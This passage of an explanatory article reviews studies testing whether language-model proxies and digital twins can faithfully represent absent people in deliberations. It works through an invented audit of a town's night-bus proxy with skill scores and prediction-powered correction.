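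The models may have been drawing on their memory of the outcome, or a real plant with real jobs may attract more support than an invented one. Even the disguised summaries mentioned the Gyeongju earthquake, the Yangsan fault and the actual construction costs, so a model could still have recognised the case.

A cleaner test is to file the proxy's forecast before the night-shift workers meet on Saturday, as with Verasight's Senate forecasts. The operator then has to leave the prompt unchanged, because adjusting it after the result would give the proxy the answer.

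### What the Korean test leaves open

The researchers gave the models only five facts about each person, none of them about energy or risk. Survey evidence suggests that relevant answers, such as a person's views on climate change or trust in the nuclear industry, would have helped more than extra demographic detail. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning switched off. The models might do better with richer profiles and stronger settings.

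The simulated deliberation was a simplified version of the real one, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Panel members received a 70-page sourcebook about two weeks before the session, according to Participedia, and they also took online lessons, questioned experts and had moderators. Their average score on an eight-question quiz about nuclear power rose from 2.8 to 6.0. The personas read two paragraph-length summaries, one for each side, that the researchers had written in about 340 Korean characters each.

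The study therefore changed the procedure as well as replacing the people. The summaries moved five of the six models towards halting, by up to 28 points, before any discussion began. Another pair of summaries might have moved them the other way. Giving the models the full sourcebook would be an easy improvement, since 70 pages is short for a current model.

The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the personas that changed sides match the people who did. The totals suggest that too many personas switched. After discussion, between 14% and 35% of them gave a different answer from the one they had given after the summaries, whereas 12% of initially decided people switched over the whole process. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the personas had to pick a side even when their real counterparts were undecided, and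 some of a model's answers change when someone simply repeats the question.

### Twelve citizens' assemblies

A second test on deliberation data covers more topics but addresses a different question. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyzes 1,980 runs with groups of five simulated participants, using 11 model set-ups and the topics of 12 real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a control.

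The main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, tracks whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, *i* and *j*, the index compares how similar their ratings C are with how similar their rankings P are:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C<sub>i</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>) − ρ(P<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>j</sub>)|

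where ρ is a correlation. Suppose two nurses' views about safety, cost and walking distance correlate at 0.6, but their rankings of the bus schemes correlate at only 0.2. The index for this pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. If their rankings come to correlate at 0.5 after a discussion, it rises to 0.8. They need not agree on a scheme. They only have to disagree about schemes roughly as much as they disagree about the considerations behind them.

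In the real assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10. In the simulated groups, it rose by about 0.03 when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, and the uncertainty range just included zero. The index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala. The models scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of discussion quality, and human participants in a European deliberative poll scored 2.98, so here too the quality of a discussion was a poor predictor of its effects.

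Flechtner also finds that the simulated groups began with about a third as much diversity of views as the human groups, and that their views then moved slightly apart, while people's views converged. This is weaker evidence against AI proxies than it seems, because the simulated participants in the main experiment had no personas. Most groups were therefore five copies of one model, whose views were nearly identical at the start and had little room to converge.

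In a more relevant pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their views and gave each simulated participant the values of one cluster. The simulated groups now started out more diverse than the human ones, with an average distance between participants of 27.7 against 18.8, probably because five cluster types are further apart than five ordinary people. After discussion, their agreement about the considerations rose nearly as much as people's did, but their agreement about what to do didn't rise. In the real assemblies, agreement about what to do had risen the most. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so the result is preliminary. The failure would still matter to an assembly, because proxies like these could accept every point about the walk to the warehouses and still rank the bus schemes exactly as before.

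### Training on human conversations

The most encouraging result comes from Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who trained models on real conversations. For *DEBATE*, they recruited 2,832 Americans and put them into 708 groups of four, each with one of 107 controversial topics. Each participant privately rated a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified" on a six-point scale and explained the rating. Participants then chatted one-to-one with each of their group's other three members, writing a short public post before each chat. After the chats, they privately rated the statement again.

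Each participant had a digital twin that was given the person's demographic details, first rating, explanation and first post. In one test, the twin read the real conversation so far and wrote the person's next message. In the other, the twins carried on the whole conversation among themselves. A separate model rated the opinion in each message from −2.5 to 2.5, and the researchers compared the twin's messages with the person's.

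On the seven topics with the most groups, GPT-5 mini's average error was 1.04 points when it read the real conversation and 1.28 when the twins talked to each other. All the other models also did worse in the second test. Small errors build up when twins respond to each other's mistakes, so a proxy that replies well to real people may still do badly in a fully simulated assembly.

The human groups barely converged, while the twins moved much closer together. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Flechtner's finding that simulated views moved slightly apart, because these twins began with the varied opinions of real people, while most of Flechtner's simulated participants began with nearly the same ones.

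Chuang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer messages written by people over its own. On topics absent from the training data, its average error in full conversations fell from 1.68 to 1.36, and its groups converged much less, close to the human pattern. The model improved in both ways even though the training used only single messages and never rewarded a realistic group outcome.

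The study is still some way from forecasting considered opinion. Its sessions lasted about half an hour, with no briefing materials or experts, and the researchers report remaining gaps in how the twins update their beliefs. The human groups also hardly converged, so a twin that ignored its partners and never changed its position would match them almost perfectly on that measure. The improvement in convergence may therefore have come from the model learning that people seldom give way, rather than learning when they do.

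Separating these explanations requires checking which individuals changed their minds. Suppose 100 night-shift workers each choose between the main line and minibuses, and 20 of them switch after a discussion. Twins that never switch will get 80 of the final answers right. If 20 twins switch at random, the number of switches is exactly right, but on average only four of those twins will belong to workers who switched, and only 68 final answers will be right. A set of twins will do better than twins that never switch only if more than half of those that switch belong to workers who also switched.

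## Checking a proxy at work in a real deliberation

A digital twin can predict correctly that a nurse will switch to minibuses and still represent her badly in a meeting. It might leave out an objection of hers that would have changed the plan, or put her view so forcefully that she would be embarrassed to read it. Comparing its predictions with her real answers does not reveal such failures, so someone also has to look at how the proxy acts in the meeting itself.

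### Does the group reach an equivalent decision?

The test that Jarrett and colleagues propose compares what the group's decision is worth to the participants when the real person takes part and when the proxy does. In symbols, the difference is

gap = max<sub>τ, Q</sub> L( E<sub>π, τ</sub>[Q(ω)], E<sub>π̃, τ</sub>[Q(ω)] )

Here π is how the real participants behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when a proxy replaces one or more of them. A decision procedure τ turns that behaviour into an outcome ω, such as a bus plan. Q gives each participant's payoff from the outcome, E averages over chance, and L measures how far apart the payoffs are with and without the proxy. The maximum is taken over procedures and payoffs, so a small gap means that using the proxy changes the payoffs little even in the worst case.

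Suppose the nurse assigns a value of 8 to a plan that keeps her early-morning bus and 3 to a plan that cuts it, but her agent knows only that she supports night buses. If the plan to cut the bus wins a vote by 40 to 10, the result is the same whether she or her agent casts her ballot, so the gap is 0. If any participant can send a plan back for redrafting, she would save the early bus but her agent would not, so the gap is 5. The agent's score across the two procedures is therefore 5.

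Jarrett and colleagues tested a simpler version on records of 1,662 written discussions involving 2,290 people in Britain. In groups of three to five, each participant gave an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. The mediator was a language model trained to write statements that a group will approve of, and it drafted a joint statement. The participants criticised the draft without seeing one another's comments, and the mediator revised it.

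The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write these critiques. In 330 discussions held out of the training data, they replaced the critiques of one person or the whole group with critiques written by a model. The statements revised using the fine-tuned models' critiques were worth about as much to the people replaced as those based on their real critiques. Models without the fine-tuning did clearly worse.

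The proxies' task was easier than it would be for most absent people. Each proxy was given the person's own opinion on the question, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions, and only had to predict their reaction to a draft. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's prediction repeated this concern, but the smaller model's prediction agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

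Replacing only one person is also a weak test with this mediator, because it tended to disregard outlying critiques. When another language model compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques, the weakest proxy fell 13 percentage points short of the best possible score when it replaced one person, and 30 points short when it replaced everyone. If the nurse is the only one who objects to a draft, such a mediator may ignore her objection even when she writes it herself. A proxy that leaves the objection out then produces an equivalent outcome and passes. People who need a proxy often hold views that nobody else in the room holds, so this flaw affects the cases that matter most.

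The payoffs came from a model that predicted how much each participant would agree with a statement. The participants never saw the new statements, and Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be the most solid basis for judging a representative. They also used only one mediator, so the experiment measures the gap for a single procedure rather than the worst case their definition requires.

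An operator can partly fix this by also running the procedure without the person's contribution. Suppose the town replays 100 small decisions and gets the original outcome in 92 of them when it uses comments from the nurse's agent, and in 90 when it leaves her comments out. Only decisions that her comments can change are of much use for testing her agent. The operator should also replay her original comments, because a mediator can write different statements from the same input.

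### How much influence the proxy has

A proxy can hold the right view and still give it too much or too little weight. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured this in discussions where five agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget among four priorities. They scored the overlap between the final budget and the one the simulated person wanted, calculated as 100 minus the total variation distance in percentage points.

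In 6,000 discussions among Google's Gemini models, the simulated people's budgets overlapped with the results by an average of 75.0 points. They also overlapped by 68.8 points with the results of discussions in which those people had no agent. Having an agent therefore added only 6.2 points, and the agent's manner could raise or lower the overlap by a good part of that amount.

| Change in the agent | Gain in overlap |
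|---|---|
| Speaks fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| States the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Follows an instruction to be least cooperative instead of most | about 3.1 points |
| Aims for 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |

The last two figures assume the effect is the same at every step of the scale. In a similar experiment with models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

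An assembly with several proxies could therefore run them all on one model, limit the length of their messages and vary the speaking order. Equal settings aren't entirely neutral, since a nurse who cares far more about the buses than others might fairly want a more stubborn agent. But if one agent is stubborn because its owner knows which instruction to type, the result is weak evidence of how strongly anyone feels.

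### An empty chair at a student assembly

In these experiments, most or all of the participants were agents. Fulay and Roy brought personas into a three-day assembly of real people, where 19 students discussed how their university could cut its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. University staff and local residents were absent.

The students spent half an hour in groups of four or five, drafting questions for a panel of experts, while the tool transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people who were missing from the conversation but might be affected by the decisions, such as a maintenance worker or a small shop owner, and gave each a short biography. The students picked one and read what that person might object to and what the group had overlooked. They could also ask the tool for a question in that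 person's name.

In a survey afterwards, the students agreed most strongly that the tool had started further discussion of missing perspectives. One praised it for finding "blind spots on demand". In response to Tony, a persona who owned a small business, one student remarked that Tony couldn't afford to care about climate change. Some groups proposed questions about the cost to small businesses that closely resembled the personas' suggestions.

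The groups rejected most of the personas' questions, though, and students complained that the questions were too general or repeated what was already on the list. The prompt probably contributed, because it included an instruction to keep questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background. An organiser could ask for questions specific to that background before concluding that the model can't produce them.

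One student feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested presenting the missing points without the invented people. Others liked the biographies because they made the concerns feel real. A facilitator proposed calling the exercise role-play. The student's suggestion seems safer for an assembly that only wants to hear new arguments, because a question like "Could small shops afford this?" is just as useful without an invented person asking it.

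The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, and there was no control group. More importantly, Fulay and Roy did not ask any shop owners or university staff whether the personas had raised their concerns. Students found the arguments useful, but the survey can't establish whether the people portrayed would have made them. Maintenance staff work on the campus, so a future test could show them the transcript the next morning.

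### What happened on Habermolt

Each agent on Habermolt, the public platform for delegated agents, represents a real user who can read its statements. The student assembly had no such users. According to Low and colleagues, Habermolt had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by May 2026.

An agent keeps a written memory of what its user has told it. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user chooses, joins those where it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion. The user may not know at the time that it has done so. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews them about the topic.

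Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview. The average similarity in meaning between two opinions in the same deliberation, on a measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when agents had longer memories, or when users ran agents on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models.

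This looks like the flattening that surveys of synthetic respondents have found, with the model's own view of a topic replacing the user's. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, compared with 766 written from memory. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users could not explain the gap by themselves, but such differences might, since people who choose to be interviewed may have more distinctive views on the topic. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate. To measure accuracy, the platform would have to ask some users for their opinion before showing them what their agent had written.

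Interviews can also create part of the opinion they record. Low and Duys give the example of a proposed ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also decides which answers to follow up, what to save and how to interpret a vague reply.

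Low and Duys offer this as an illustration, but a platform could test it by randomly choosing which question each user hears first. If 60% of users who hear one question first are recorded as supporting the ban, compared with 40% of those who hear the other first, the choice of opening question changes recorded support by 20 percentage points. Asking every user both questions would reduce the problem, and keeping the transcript would let users see where their recorded opinions came from.

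### Whether a joint statement represents its members

After writing opinions, Habermolt's agents propose joint statements and rank them all. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Low and colleagues compared this process with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants compared with a plain summary by a single model. They also judged how ready each statement was to put into practice.

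| | Habermolt's process | One model told to be specific |
|---|---|---|
| More representative than the plain summary, GPT judge | 62% | 26% |
| More representative than the plain summary, Claude judge | 93% | 87% |
| Ready for practice (1 to 5), GPT judge | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Ready for practice (1 to 5), Claude judge | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that statements become less representative as they become more practical. The GPT judge's scores strongly support this, but the Claude judge scored the specific statement only 6 points lower on representativeness and much higher on practicality. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about using a model as the judge. Both judges also worked from the agents' memories and opinions, so any mistakes in those would carry over into the scores. Asking the users which statement they preferred would have been a better test.

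In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested whether joint statements could preserve the disagreements inside Swiss political parties. Each of 138 lawmakers from six parties had an agent with access to a structured record of the lawmaker's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. The agents discussed 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. A mediator drafted statements for each party, the agents commented, and the mediator revised its drafts over five rounds.

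To measure representation, Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. The agents then rated how well a statement represented them, from 1 to 5. The statement's coverage is the share of the K factions whose average rating r̄<sub>k</sub> is at least 3.75:

coverage = (1/K) × number of factions with r̄<sub>k</sub> ≥ 3.75

Every faction counts equally, so a statement that satisfies a faction of nine lawmakers but not a faction of two has 50% coverage. This measure would suit the night shift well, because a statement acceptable to the hospital staff but not to the smaller group of warehouse staff could not score above 50%.

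The agents' statements usually covered more factions than the party's own press release. They did clearly better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, on 9 of 10 for the centrist party Die Mitte, and on 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But the press releases were written for voters, while the agents that rated the statements had also helped revise them, so we should expect the agents to prefer text written to meet their own objections.

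To check the agents, Gudiño-Rosero had a model rate the press releases again, using what the lawmakers themselves had said about each proposal. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. One of the best coverage results therefore comes from a party whose agents agreed poorly with their lawmakers' speeches. When the speeches replaced the agents' records in the main comparison, Die Mitte's advantage remained, at 6 of 7 proposals, but the liberal FDP's fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7.

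Even the ratings based on speeches came from a language model. Swiss lawmakers are easy to find, and a few dozen of them could have rated the statements themselves. Until lawmakers do this, the coverage scores show mainly that agents can agree on a text that other agents of the same kind rate as broad.

### Why few people correct their agents

On Habermolt, users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys think the main reason is that little depends on the result, so few people go back to check what their agent said. People who could lose their early bus might check more often, but nobody has tested this.

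The platform tries to bring users back with a weekly email. A language model compares each of the agent's unreviewed actions with the user's stored memory and estimates the risk that it misrepresents the user. The email's headline is the riskiest action, with a link to the page where the user can change it. This makes good use of a busy person's attention, but it misses errors in the memory itself. If the agent misunderstood the nurse in the interview and saved the mistake, the model will rate an opinion that repeats the mistake as low risk.

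The platform also can't estimate how often agents are wrong overall from flagged statements alone, because it picks those statements for being likely errors. It would need to send users some randomly chosen statements as well.

People made few corrections. Low and colleagues describe 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong, about half of them after an email like this. Several users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a second position that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The prompt's instructions to open with a clear claim and not use "however" or other hedges may well have caused some of the overstatement.

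In three of the 12 exchanges, the user gave up without saving a new version. One of these users had objected to an opinion favoring world government, pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent revised the opinion to acknowledge this history but kept the original conclusion. Even a successful correction changed the agent's memory only for future deliberations and left similar mistakes in past ones.

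### Why approval is not enough

Users' explicit approval is weak evidence that a proxy is accurate, and their silence is weaker still, though an operator may be tempted to count it as approval if most users never object. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found that approval was weak evidence with 12 people in Britain. Each helped build an agent to express their preferences about energy use at home. They corrected its description of them, compared its answers with their own on three scenarios, and refined it where it was wrong. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that it represented them well.

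Fell then put new scenarios to the people and their agents separately. Some agents agreed with their owners every time about whether to support a proposal, and others almost never did. One proposal was to slow down the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner disagreed about whether to support it, the agent was in favour and the owner was against. The owners worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents talked about benefits to the grid.

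Several things could have made the owners overconfident. They had seen their agents respond only to scenarios where they could correct the answers. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own because it was better expressed, and a few changed their minds to match it. One owner had supported a rule about when households could use cheap energy. Their agent pointed out that some households would struggle to comply, and the owner then praised it for capturing "everything that I would want".

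The sample is tiny, the agents ran on GPT-5, and people's answers to unfamiliar questions vary from day to day, so the exact amount of disagreement means little. But the pattern is a problem for any check that relies on asking people whether they like what their agent said. A nurse who reads a fluent statement in her name may adopt it, so she should answer the question herself before reading the agent's statement.

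Satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy in larger samples too. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans take part in three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. Participants rated joining a discussion with four AI agents 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent to such a discussion 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy 6.1. The researchers report that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single system and joining the discussion themselves, but this is the most favourable of three measures. The other two give about 58% and 40%.

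Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Some missed having control over the discussion, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". An operator should ask participants about these things, but the answers measure how people experienced being represented, so they can't replace a comparison with held-out answers.

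### Letting the proxy abstain

A proxy that has to answer every question will sometimes guess. Habermolt prompts its agents to say they have no clear position when the user's profile gives no clear signal. Low and Duys see a central technical problem in teaching agents to distinguish having a basis for an answer from guessing.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested a simple form of abstention with 88 paid online survey respondents. Each person answered three surveys on subjects such as crime and immigration. GPT-4o, acting as the person's "twin", used these answers to predict 43 more on a seven-point scale. The twin answered a question only when the model gave its prediction a probability above 75%, and otherwise left it to the person. People also answered the questions the twin answered, before seeing its predictions.

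The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points. The average error over all the questions was 1.22, which implies an error of about 1.48 on the questions the twins left to people. The model's confidence was therefore a useful guide to its accuracy. But Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold by experiment, so it may work less well on new questions. They also did not compare the twins with a simple rule such as giving the most common answer. The model may have been most confident on questions where nearly everyone agrees, which the twins could answer accurately with little information about each person.

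Abstention can distort a group's totals. Suppose 70 of 100 night-shift workers want the main line and 30 want minibuses. Their twins answer for 60 of the first 70 but only 10 of the other 30, perhaps because minibus supporters' views are less predictable. Every answer is correct, yet 86% of the answers favor the main line, compared with 70% of the workers. The operator has to ask the 30 workers whose twins abstained, or at least report how many twins abstained and which workers they represented.

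An agent should also distinguish "she is undecided" from "I don't know what she thinks". The people in Fell's study sometimes chose neither option, but their agents never did. If the nurse is torn between the two schemes, her agent can report that as her opinion, but it should abstain on parking charges if she has never mentioned them.

### Keeping a record that people can correct

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists ways in which agents fail the people they act for. People may not know what role an agent is playing or what it has done. They may be unable to stop or redirect it, or to repair the damage afterwards. In an assembly, a public record of the proxy's statements would deal with much of this. For the nurse's agent, it might look like this:

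| Statement at the assembly | Label | The nurse's response |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the night bus to stop at the hospital. | Her instruction | Confirmed |
| She would pay a higher fare for it. | Agent's inference | "It got me wrong" |
| She prefers the main line even after seeing the budget. | Agent's forecast | "I have changed my mind" |
| No view on parking charges. | Abstention | Answered it herself |

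Without the labels, listeners couldn't tell that the statement about fares was an inference and the one about the hospital was an instruction. Each label should appear beside its statement, or whoever reads the statement aloud should say the label too, because few listeners will look it up later.

The responses separate errors from changes of mind, as Low and colleagues recommend. If the nurse changed her mind after reading the budget, the agent may have described her earlier view correctly, and counting this as an error would understate its accuracy. Either response should still update what the assembly believes about her current view. After an error, the operator should also check the agent's earlier statements for any that rest on the same mistake.

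Corrections help only if they arrive before the vote takes effect. The nurse reads the record in the morning, so if the vote took effect at midnight, she can complain but can't change the result. When the proxies' votes could change the result, the assembly could treat it as provisional until the following evening and recount if corrections come in. Otherwise it need not wait.

The assembly should publish how many people read their record, how many confirmed or corrected something, and how many never replied. If 8 of 91 people make corrections and the rest say nothing, the operator can't report that 83 were satisfied. Phoning ten of those 83, chosen at random, would give a rough idea of whether they agreed with their record or had never read it.

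A group persona has no owner to send the record to. The organiser can recruit several night-shift workers in advance, ask them the assembly's questions the day after it meets, and only then show them what the persona said. If they disagree about whether it represented their views, the record should include the disagreement.

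## A full audit worked through with numbers

An operator who wants to rely on a proxy has to combine the separate checks into one audit, and the order of the steps matters. Someone who sees the real answers before choosing the questions or the prompt will tend to choose ones that favour the proxy, often without noticing.

### The steps in order

1. State the use and the target. "Tell the assembly what night-shift workers would conclude about five bus proposals after a day's deliberation" is a claim that somebody can test. "Give the night shift a voice" is not.
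2. Fix the questions and the pass marks, and publish both with a date.
3. Recruit members of the absent group by lot, from the most complete list available.
4. Assign them at random, half to deliberate and half only to answer the survey twice.
5. Freeze the proxy's model version, prompt and settings, and file its forecasts before anyone deliberates.
6. Compare its errors with those of simple baselines, including no change.
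7. Repeat the forecasts with other prompts and other models.
8. Ask members of the group whether they endorse the proxy's reasons.
9. Publish the failures with everything else.

The questions in step 2 should include some on which nobody expects opinion to move, because a proxy that forecasts a shift on every question looks accurate wherever people do shift. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

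In step 4, the random draw comes after every worker has agreed to attend on the Saturday, so the two halves differ only by chance. This avoids the problem with the control group in America in One Room. The half who stay at home can have places at a later session, which gives them a reason to answer the second survey.

It is safest to run the surveys face to face. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), that human respondents may use AI to answer. If AI writes the answers, the audit is worthless because it scores one model against another.

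### An invented town

The numbers in this example are invented and replace those of the earlier bus example. A town has 2,000 night-shift workers. It draws 600 names from employers' rosters and invites those workers to a Saturday deliberation, and 240 agree to come. The town then draws 120 of the 240 to deliberate, in ten groups of 12. The other 120 only answer the two surveys.

The proxy is a language model that reads each worker's roster details, such as age, workplace and finishing time, and forecasts how that worker would answer after the Saturday. The town averages the forecasts for all 2,000 workers and files the results on the Friday. The table shows the percentage supporting each proposal. The real figures come from the 120 deliberators.

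| Proposal | Before | After | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the night route to the warehouses | 40 | 52 | 49 |
| Cut some stops to make the journey faster | 55 | 57 | 60 |
| Take minibus bookings only by app | 62 | 54 | 63 |
| Charge more after midnight | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Hold the 6 a.m. bus until handover ends | 48 | 60 | 50 |

The proxy misses considered opinion by 3, 3, 9, 5 and 10 points, an average of 6.0. The no-change baseline does slightly worse, with an average miss of 7.4 points. But the town built the proxy to forecast considered opinion, and it is closer to current opinion, which it misses by an average of 5.0 points.

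A skill score puts the comparison with the baseline into one number. If b<sub>k</sub> is support for proposal *k* before deliberation, d<sub>k</sub> is support afterwards and f<sub>k</sub> is the proxy's forecast, then

skill score = 1 − Σ (f<sub>k</sub> − d<sub>k</sub>)² / Σ (b<sub>k</sub> − d<sub>k</sub>)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, the no-change baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline is negative. Unlike the skill measure for individual answers, this one has no test-retest ceiling, so sampling error would normally keep even a perfect proxy below 1. The proxy's squared errors add up to 9 + 9 + 81 + 25 + 100 = 224, and the baseline's to 144 + 4 + 64 + 9 + 144 = 365. The skill score is 1 − 224/365, or about 0.39.

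The proxy got the direction of change wrong on app booking, which its respectable-sounding score doesn't show. The workers' support fell by 8 points, while the proxy predicted a 1-point rise. An assembly that trusted the proxy would have believed that deliberation makes people slightly keener on the app.

The proxy gets the other four directions right, but its figure is above the workers' starting point on all five proposals, so it may just lean towards saying yes. Adding 5 points, the proxy's average lean, to every "before" figure would also get four of the five directions right, with a skill score of 0.23. The town could have tested for this lean by wording half of the proposals the other way round, for example "keep the night route as it is". A proxy that leans towards yes would be too high on those as well.

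### What five proposals can settle

Nearly all of the proxy's advantage also comes from one proposal, the warehouse route, and the workers' real opinion on that proposal is uncertain. Without it, the proxy's squared errors add up to 215 and the baseline's to 221, which gives a skill score of 0.03.

With 120 deliberators, the 52% has a margin of error of about 9 points. This widens to about 11 after adjusting for the groups of 12, assuming the same correlation of 0.05 within groups as for the Dallas panel. The survey-only group ends at 42% on the same proposal, also with a margin of about 9. The proxy's 49% is therefore compatible with both the considered opinion (41 to 63%) and the current opinion of workers who did not deliberate (33 to 51%), and we can't tell from one question which of the two it reflects.

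The two groups ended 10 points apart, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the result can't even show that deliberation changed anything. Comparing each worker's second answer with their first would narrow the margin if most workers answer consistently, which is a good reason to survey both groups twice.

The apparent error in direction on app booking is also uncertain. Suppose that 19 of the 120 deliberators moved away from the app and 10 moved towards it. The net fall is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

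The averages have the same weakness. Even a perfect proxy would miss the results of a 120-person panel by about 4 points on average, so the difference between 5.0 and 6.0 doesn't show that the proxy fits current opinion better.

More deliberators would help, but a margin of 5 points would take about 600 of them after accounting for the groups, nearly a third of the night shift. Adding questions is much easier. America in One Room asked its participants about 47 proposals, and a town could ask about 30 in a survey of ordinary length. The errors would not be fully independent, because the same people answer every question, but a lucky result on one proposal could no longer determine the score.

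### Other versions of the proxy, and its reasons

The town then writes two more versions of the prompt and runs all three on three models, which makes nine proxies. Kumagae and Kaneko also varied the prompts in their test. They randomly gave each synthetic respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three persona formats, and shuffled the order of the questions and of the personal details.

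In the invented audit, the nine skill scores range from −0.35 to 0.46, with a median of 0.12. The frozen proxy's 0.39 is the second best. The town did not pick this proxy after seeing the scores, so 0.39 is a fair score, but the same proxy would probably score closer to the median on five new proposals. If the town had run all nine and reported only the 0.46, that score would have meant very little.

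A provider may also update a model without notice after an audit, so Rothschild and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of reference data through it from time to time. The town could put the five proposals to its proxy every month and treat the audit as expired if the answers drift.

The workers' view of the proxy's reasons can reveal things that can't be seen in the percentages. After the final survey, 60 of the deliberators read three reasons for or against each proposal, without being told the source of each. One comes from the proxy, one from a colleague and one from a day worker guessing what the night shift thinks. For the app, the proxy's reason is that passengers could see when their minibus will arrive, and 15 of the 60 endorse it. The colleague's reason is that warehouse staff have to leave their phones in lockers, and 41 endorse it. The locker rule plausibly explains the proxy's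 worst direction error, since the roster data doesn't mention lockers.

On the warehouse route, the proxy was only 3 points off, but just 18 of the 60 endorsed its reason, that a longer route would attract employers. The workers cared about the walk. A proxy that gets the percentage right for a reason most people don't share may well get it wrong when the plan changes, for instance if the planners offer a lit footpath instead of a bus. High endorsement would be only weak evidence that the proxy had found people's actual reason, because people also approve of statements that are merely well put.

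| Pass mark set in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error against considered opinion of 7 points or less | 6.0: passed |
| Skill score of at least 0.25 | 0.39: passed |
| Right direction wherever opinion moves by 5 points or more | Wrong on app booking: failed |
| Workers endorse its reasons more often than a day worker's guesses | On two proposals of five: failed |

The third pass mark was badly chosen, since a panel of this size can show a 5-point movement by chance. The town should say so when it publishes, and set a better mark next time. It should not drop the mark now, because an operator who may discard flawed tests will find flaws mainly in the tests that the proxy failed. The town follows its own rules and does not present these forecasts to the assembly. It still has the answers of 120 workers who deliberated, which are better evidence than the forecasts could have been.

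### Correcting the proxy with real answers

A biased proxy can still be of some use to a town that has real answers to correct it with. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a model's predictions for everybody with real answers from a few:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n) Σ [y<sub>i</sub> − f(x<sub>i</sub>)]

The first term is the average prediction for all N workers. The second is the average gap between the real answer y<sub>i</sub> and the prediction f(x<sub>i</sub>) among the n workers who answered. On the warehouse route, the proxy's average forecast is 49% for the whole night shift and 47% for the 120 deliberators, who actually ended at 52%. It was 5 points too low for the people the town could check, so the town adds 5 points for everybody:

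49 + (52 − 47) = 54%

The sum can also start from the survey, as 52 + (49 − 47). The proxy predicts 2 points more support among the whole night shift than among the people who came, perhaps because too few warehouse workers came, so the method adds those 2 points to the survey result. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that multiplies this adjustment by a number λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at 0.5 the estimate is 53%, and with λ at 0 the town ignores the proxy and reports 52%.

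The correction works no matter how biased the model is. If the model is 20 points too low for everyone, the second term adds 20 points. But the model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it, so a town that tuned its prompt on the 120 deliberators' answers would need answers from new deliberators.

The method has a smaller margin of error than an ordinary survey of the same size because the real answers are needed only to estimate the part of opinion that the model cannot predict. If the predictions account for a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a sample of n people is as precise as an ordinary survey of about n/(1 − R²) people. With an R² of 0.10, a sample of 120 deliberators would be as precise as an ordinary survey of 133, and the margin would fall from 8.9 points to 8.5.

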